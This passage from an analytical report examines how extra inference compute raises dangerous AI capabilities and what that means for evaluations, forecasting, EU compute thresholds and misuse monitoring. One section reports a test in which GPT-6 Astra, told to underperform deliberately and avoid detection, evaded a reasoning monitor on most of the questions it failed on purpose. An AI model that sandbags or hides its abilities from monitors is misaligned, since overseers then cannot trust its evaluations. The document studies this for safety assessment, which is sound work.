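These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, since we would also see thirty failures if the model could not do the task at all. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that p stays the same, and that the attacker works under the evaluator's conditions. If a faulty tool caused all the failures, even 10,000 of them would be little evidence about an attacker whose tool works. Failures with a budget of a million tokens also put no limit on the chance of success with 50 million.

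Evaluators also have to be careful when combining failures from different tasks. If a model fails three times on each of 100 tasks, the 300 failures show that its average success rate is probably below 1%. But three failures on a single task are compatible with a 63% success rate on it. An attacker who needs only one of the 100 tasks may therefore have a good chance of success, even though the average is low.

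### What developers' reports contain

In 2024 and early 2025, developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, typically described 10 to 30 attempts per task. Some 2026 reports use similar or smaller numbers. Anthropic made 30 attempts at each Cybench challenge with Claude Opus 4.6 and ten with Mythos Preview, and both models succeeded every time. According to *Section 3*, a digest of the security results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic made 250 attempts on Firefox browser crashes, five for each of 50 kinds of crash. On another test, with 1,507 tasks, it reported a single-attempt success rate of 83%.

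If a model had failed all five attempts at one kind of crash, its true success rate on that kind could still be as high as 45%. A broad test with few attempts per task estimates the average well, but it is weak evidence of which individual tasks a persistent user could complete.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports three samples per question in tests of deliberate underperformance and ten runs per task in a test of whether monitors can detect cheating. For multi-message attacks on the model's safeguards, it shows how often the model stays safe as the attacker makes more attempts. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI therefore already reports success as a function of the attacker's budget, at least for safeguards.

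Token budgets vary more than the number of attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* plots the steps completed in AISI's simulated company attack against tokens, up to 100 million. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave the limit for one evaluation as a million tokens, but a correction six days later changed this to unlimited. Anyone who calculated a gain from extra compute using the original figure would have had the wrong baseline.

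OpenAI says that its capability results are a lower bound, and that longer runs, other scaffolds or further training could reveal more. The warning is sensible but doesn't indicate how far above the bound the true capability might be. To estimate that, a reader needs the score at several budgets, the number of attempts at each task, and the number of tasks on which every attempt failed.

Independent evaluators often can't collect this information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators who have to use the public product also face rate limits that may prevent statistically significant results, and safeguards that hide what the model can do. If each run takes an hour, 5,800 runs take eight months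 one at a time, or six days with 40 at once, so a rate limit can make the test impossible.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest level allows evaluators only to send requests and read replies, with minimal information about the model. The highest includes access to the model's internal workings and permission to train it further. That permission would let outsiders create the second checkpoint for the proposed study themselves. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access raises the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time, but they think technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with both.

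### Forecasting from cheap runs

Forecasting could replace many of these expensive runs. Kazdan and colleagues' method applies to repeated attempts at the same problem, but a user can also vary the request, and some versions may work far better than others.

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release and then receive billions, so the worst request after release is likely to be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this case in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model's reply would show the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even when every reply so far has been harmless. They then extrapolated from the ten requests with the highest probabilities to forecast the risk after release.

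The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest scores approaches one of three standard shapes. They assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the highest score expected among n requests rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

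Each tenfold increase in requests moves the logarithm of the highest p closer to zero by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor again gives an exponent of 2.67 for 10,000 requests, or about one in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 requests, or about one in 60. The risk from the worst request therefore grows far faster than a simple average would suggest.

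Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of whether models would reveal dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

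A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of only the highest, had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific reply, which a model's developer can calculate with little compute. A more realistic test sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for useful information in any form. In that test, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

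Jones and colleagues also asked whether someone with a fixed budget should generate requests with a cheap, weaker model or an expensive, stronger one. Their forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. They were more accurate when the choice mattered more, reaching 79% when the true results differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

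The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that users don't adapt to the model's replies. It therefore suits independent repetition better than iteration with feedback, where each failure shapes the next attempt. The forecasts covered increases of up to a thousandfold, so forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion would go far beyond the tested range. Because each forecast uses only ten data points, it can change considerably with the choice of test set. For tasks that take hours, even estimating the probabilities to extrapolate from would require many expensive runs.

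Later work tries to make those estimates more exact or produce them with less compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) efficiently estimates the risk of each request, then forecasts the chance that at least one of n new requests will exceed a danger threshold. For example, if one request in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, a set of 10,000 new requests has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) focuses on precisely estimating the probabilities of individual rare events, which could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

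### Gains measured in training compute

Researchers have also expressed the benefit of external methods as the amount of training compute that would have achieved the same result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, an analyst measures the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without the added method, then estimates the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the method. The gain is C′ divided by C, so a gain of 5 means that the method helped as much as using five times the training compute.

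Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and some had gains above 20. For instance, having a trained verifier choose the best of 100 solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Asking a model to think step by step, which is now part of default use, gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests, at ten times the usual cost.

Davidson and colleagues relied on other papers' results rather than running their own experiments. They could often calculate only a lower limit, and had little confidence in any single figure. Expressing a method's benefit as an equivalent increase in training compute also gives odd results when more training adds little. Suppose a method adds 7 points. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, the method is equivalent to a fivefold increase. If each tenfold increase adds only 2 points,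 the method is equivalent to an increase of more than 3,000-fold, although it helps the user no more than before.

Their comparison also assumes that the extra compute goes into general pre-training, whereas a well-optimised model has been trained for the task. The proposed study could use a simpler version, measuring how much task-specific training matches the effect of a $10 budget. In the invented results above, the trained checkpoint did better with $1 than the earlier one did with $10 at every level of difficulty. The training therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in budget, but raising the trained checkpoint's budget to $10 still added 35 points on medium tasks.

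### What could distort the result

If a task leaked into the training data, the trained checkpoint would succeed at once, so it would gain less from a larger budget and training would seem to have already provided that gain. A leak can have the opposite effect if the model can search the web, because a longer run leaves more time to find the answer online. When Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on a web-research test, it found 11 more problems that a group of cooperating agents had solved in an unintended way. It removed the leaks and reran those problems, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

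A model can score much lower on newer tasks. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, noze lists a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but 39.0% on a version of the test dated June to August 2026. The older tasks may have leaked or the newer ones may be harder, and the two scores alone don't show which.

A fixed scaffold could also favour the later checkpoint, especially if the developer used it in training. Running the whole study with two quite different scaffolds would double the cost, but would show whether the interaction depends on the scaffold.

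Refusals can also decide the outcome of a test. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on its actual answers and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%, so the model passed it only when refusals counted as successes. Counting them this way gives a cautious upper limit, but it would be misleading in the proposed study. A model that refused every time would seem to have no room for improvement, even though extra compute might improve its answers a lot if it didn't refuse. OpenAI uses a helpful-only version of the model for its most serious biological evaluations.

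A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do this, both lowered their scores on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose. For Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert underperformance reliably. These tests show that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but they don't show that it does so on its own. If only one of the two checkpoints underperformed deliberately, the difference between them could look like an effect of training.

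Further training can help test for this. If a short round of training on a few examples suddenly produces a high success rate, the model probably had the ability already. Charnock and colleagues add that reading a model's reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. However, the results for Astra suggest this is becoming less dependable.

In conditions without feedback, someone who doesn't know the solution should choose a single answer, using only the checks that the chosen actor would have. The study should count the task as solved only if that answer is correct. The researchers could also report how often at least one answer was correct, which would show how much a better way of choosing might improve the results.

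### From test scores to completed projects

Even a perfect version of this study would measure success on tasks rather than whole projects. Human-uplift trials compare what people achieve with a model to what others achieve without it. OpenAI says that such trials in the laboratory could still change its conclusion about the biological risk of GPT-6 Astra, although the model scored above OpenAI's thresholds on three of four written tests of laboratory skill.

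The 153-participant trial from the previous section (Hong and colleagues, 2026) has a useful design to follow. It assigned people at random and measured what they completed in a laboratory instead of how well they wrote about it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI heavily may also be more skilled or more determined.

A trial to measure the effect of extra compute would need three groups. The first would have ordinary tools such as web search, the second would also use the model in the default way, and the third would have the same model with a large compute budget and a scaffold for managing long runs. The difference in performance between the second and third groups would measure the benefit of the extra compute. A trial with only the first and third groups could find a large benefit from AI without showing whether the larger budget contributed to it. All participants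 would work on a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of people succeeded without AI, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised success to about 27%. Detecting a rise from 10% with default use to 15% with a large budget would take about 680 people in each of those two groups. A trial that size would be very expensive in laboratory biology. Security exercises would be more practical because participants could complete them in days on isolated computers, and a program could check the results.

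A trial of this kind would estimate the rise in one group's chance of success, which is one term in the expression for added risk. The number of people who would make a real attempt and the damage they could do would have to come from other evidence. Volunteers also know they are in a study, so they have no reason to fear being caught and may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive.

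## What the answer changes in safety rules

Developers usually test a model once before release and choose its safeguards based on the results. The more risk a larger inference budget would add, the sooner those safeguards could become inadequate.

Suppose a developer would add safeguards if a model could complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 10% in default use. Suppose also that a likely attacker's inference budget doubles every six months. If each doubling adds five percentage points, as in AISI's example from security tasks, the model reaches 20% for that attacker within a year. If each doubling adds one point, this takes five years, and by then newer models will probably matter more. If the gains were as small as on HealthBench, where 625 times the usual budget added a third of a point, the model would in practice never reach 20%.

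A test at the default compute budget is nearly enough if extra compute adds little, provided the small average gain doesn't hide a few tasks with large gains. Where the gain is large, the test result becomes out of date as budgets grow and prices fall. MIRI found that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI capability fell by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a score that costs $10,000 to reach today would cost about $137 a year from now. The estimate is rough, since other ways of averaging the same data gave factors of 27 and 32,000. Much of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, so the price of using any one model may fall more slowly.

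### What the EU threshold counts

The best-known legal threshold is in the EU AI Act. Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, manage its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or attack. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists the threshold as still in force in September 2026 and says it does not mention inference.

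Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count computation toward the total if it improves the model before deployment, and this can include inference. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains the model on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the resulting data is public. If a user generates 100 answers after release and keeps the best ten, none of that computation counts. The user may use the same amount of compute and select the same answers as the developer, but this doesn't change the model.

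Developers also leave evaluation compute out of the total, so testing a model with a very large compute budget doesn't bring it closer to the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but the Commission follows them in enforcement. According to the guidelines, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

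Ansari's description fits the threshold but not all the rules around it. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. Signatories agree to consider the available inference compute in their risk assessments, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, and the code lists inference compute as one possible trigger.

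These provisions apply only to models that the law already classes as posing systemic risk. Inference compute therefore affects how developers should assess such a model, but the threshold for that class does not count it. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. It can use either power to respond to a model that turns out to be much stronger with a lot of inference compute, but only after somebody notices the difference.

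### Ord's case against training thresholds

In 2025, Ord argued that inference scaling during deployment could break the approach of regulating models by their training compute. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold.

The example rests on earlier estimates that ten times the inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. Ord suggests a rule of thumb:

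effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) is therefore equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude, from 10²⁴ to about 10^26.8.

Even 10,000 times the usual inference compute for a single task is small compared with the compute used to train the model. Ord's rough figures for a model of GPT-4's generation are ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Ten thousand times the usual answer is ten million tokens, or about a millionth of the training total. A company couldn't afford that for every customer question, but someone with a few important tasks could, so Ord expected the problem to appear in those tasks first.

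Regulators could try to add inference compute to the total, but the amount depends on how people use the model after its developer finishes it. Ord points out that the thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, not dangerous uses of them. He suggests that regulators could keep the high threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference compute. He thinks this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear. It would probably also cover most new language models above the lower threshold, since training for long reasoning has become standard.

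### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ord thought the main obstacle to his scenario was that many inference methods plateaued. In a 2026 analysis published by MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla looked for such plateaus and estimated how much inference can replace a given amount of training. The analysis was written during a fellowship at MIRI and doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views. MIRI has an interest in the answer because its technical governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²².

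Ruiloba Portilla combined published scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four benchmarks he used covered science questions, competition mathematics, expert-level questions and reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for models with similar training compute and for models released in the same half-year.

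In every release period, scores rose with token use and then levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. The analysis equates this tenfold increase in training compute with 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, or a factor of 25. But the token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and the analysis does not explain the discrepancy.

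This result agrees with Ord's rule. If 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference replace one order of magnitude of training, then one order of inference replaces about 0.7 orders of training, which is the figure Ord used. By this estimate, raising a model from the 10²⁴ level of training compute to the 10²⁷ level would take about 16,000 times the usual inference, compared with 10,000 in Ord's example. Ruiloba Portilla disagrees with Ord that the trade continues that far, because each level of training compute seems to have a performance ceiling that more inference can't raise.

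The evidence for the ceiling is weaker than the evidence for the exchange rate, because each curve joins results from different models. A band with very high token use may include models that produce long, unfocused output, which lowers the average even though no individual model has stopped improving. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this by tracking the same model as its token budget grew, and found no plateau on the security puzzles within 50 million tokens.

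The token budgets were also small. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens would be about 8,000 per question. At that scale, the data mostly cover a model's internal reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that he didn't study repeated sampling and filtering, that the benchmarks lean towards science and tasks with checkable answers, and that his training compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

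One comparison in the analysis controls for more variables. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points from the same increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations that require tools, the smaller model gained more. A single exchange rate between training and inference compute therefore can't be right for every task. On work like SciCode, extra inference is a poor substitute for training, and the gap between the two models widens as both are given more tokens.

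The exchange rate matters for the higher compute threshold that some experts want in Europe. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years and listed a new threshold among the possible remedies. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, models trained with 10²⁵ would no longer trigger the presumption. If the rate on GPQA Diamond also holds at this level, such a model could match one at the new threshold by using 14 to 25 times as much inference compute. Ordinary users could easily use that much, so with a higher threshold the Commission would rely more on its power to designate individual models.

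Ord described a second threat to thresholds, in which developers use heavily scaled inference to produce better training data, train a new model on it and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla found this harder to dismiss because inference has become so cheap, though public data don't show whether developers are doing it. The EU total includes part of that compute because it counts inference used to generate private training data. It leaves out the compute used to train a parent model that a developer distils into a new one.

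### Testing for an actor instead of a model

If training compute is an unreliable guide to what users can achieve, safety rules have to rely more on testing. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, used the term "inference gain" for capability improvements that come from more compute at inference time. They treat it as one of three main ways to improve a system without a better base model. The other two are enhancements made after training, such as better scaffolds, and restricted assets, such as classified data. They worry that a developer testing a model before release can't try everything that later users will.

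They therefore propose that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than search for the absolute limit of its ability. They say that developers are increasingly taking this approach already. A test might represent a criminal group with $10,000 and one month. The money limits how many attempts the group can make, and the month limits how many long attempts it can make in sequence. If each run takes three days and depends on the result of the one before, the group can make only ten, whatever its budget.

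Stating the budget in money also keeps the standard up to date. A rule that requires tests with 100 million tokens will become too lenient as tokens get cheaper. A $10,000 budget covers more tokens as prices fall, although someone still has to repeat the test to find out what the money now buys. Goemans and colleagues recommend re-evaluating released models when new techniques appear. They think forecasting is especially promising for inference gain because performance often follows regular scaling laws.

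Many of the most impressive results from added systems used models at or near the frontier, which supports the objection that the base model still sets the limit. One example is Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with a debugger and other tools and found a previously unknown software flaw. If the base model does set the limit, regulators could keep concentrating on the few companies that build frontier models.

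Their reply was that more actors may reach a dangerous level, as the earlier table of invented actors shows. It included five organisations with $1 million each and 50 criminal groups with $5,000 each. If a dangerous result costs $1 million to obtain, only the five organisations can afford it. If the cost falls to $5,000, all 55 actors can, which is eleven times as many, even though the most that anyone can do with the model hasn't changed.

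The reply works when extra inference can bring weaker or cheaper models up to the dangerous level. Goemans and colleagues cite a new inference method that helped Qwen3-4B, a small open model, match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. But GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack before using all its tokens, and in such cases the objection still holds. A developer can't tell in advance which case applies to a new capability, so tests need to include cheaper models with large budgets as well as the newest model with an ordinary budget.

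### Limits and monitoring after release

Governments and companies could also limit inference compute, watch for unusual use or check who the customers are. These measures help mainly when most of the harm comes from large compute budgets rather than default use.

Ansari rated twenty such mechanisms using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. He classed fifteen as currently deployable, which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. He judged each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who modifies the model or builds a scaffold for it. The table shows six mechanisms that bear on large inference budgets. The rows add up to less than twelve because some mechanisms don't apply to every adversary.

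| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | Deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens | Deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Identifying customers and tracing requests | Deployable | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access control for each customer | Deployable | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rate limits | Deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Measuring energy and cost per request | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 |

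The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five and differed by one level on the other two. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

Providers already limit how fast customers can use their models, but mainly for billing, capacity and abuse prevention. When Ansari collected the data, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and a higher tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to ten million tokens. If all the tokens in a 100-million-token run counted as input, the run would take about two days at the lower limit and ten minutes at the higher one. A limit that prevented such runs would also affect legitimate users, since public evaluations of software engineering allow up to about 16 million tokens for a single task.

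Monitoring could be more selective. Goemans and colleagues think that unusual patterns of compute use might reveal misuse if the harmful task needs far more inference than ordinary work, but they doubt that these patterns will stay unusual enough. False alarms would also limit even a good detector. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is misusing a model, and a monitor flags 90% of those customers and 1% of the rest. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers would be misusing the model. If a second monitor checked content, had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 45% of the customers flagged by both monitors would be misusing the model.

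Goemans and colleagues favour combining signals. A spike in compute use together with a warning from a content classifier might justify inspecting selected records, unless the activity fits the legitimate purpose of a verified customer. Checking customers' identity and purpose would help providers decide whether that exception applies. According to Ansari, providers already authenticate accounts and can trace requests to them, but they don't carry out full identity checks as banks do. Critics have called such checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules, and nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is legally and commercially practical.

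These measures have little effect on people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Ansari treats this use as a gap in his ratings and doesn't rate it separately.

Ord thinks inference scaling makes open-weight models less dangerous, because each user has to pay for the computation that makes them powerful. He compares two models of equal ability, and the one that needs much more inference to reach that ability is indeed harder to use widely. Goemans and colleagues think inference scaling makes open-weight models more dangerous, because extra computation helps them catch up with closed models. They compare the same open model with a small and a large inference budget, and the large budget can only add to what its users can do.

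The price determines which effect matters more. AISI estimates that a long security run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so the cost Ord had in mind would stop almost nobody. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't add a usage limit later, so before release it has to test the model with the largest budget users are likely to afford during the years the model remains useful. The developer of a hosted model can start with a smaller test and tighten access if later results are worse.
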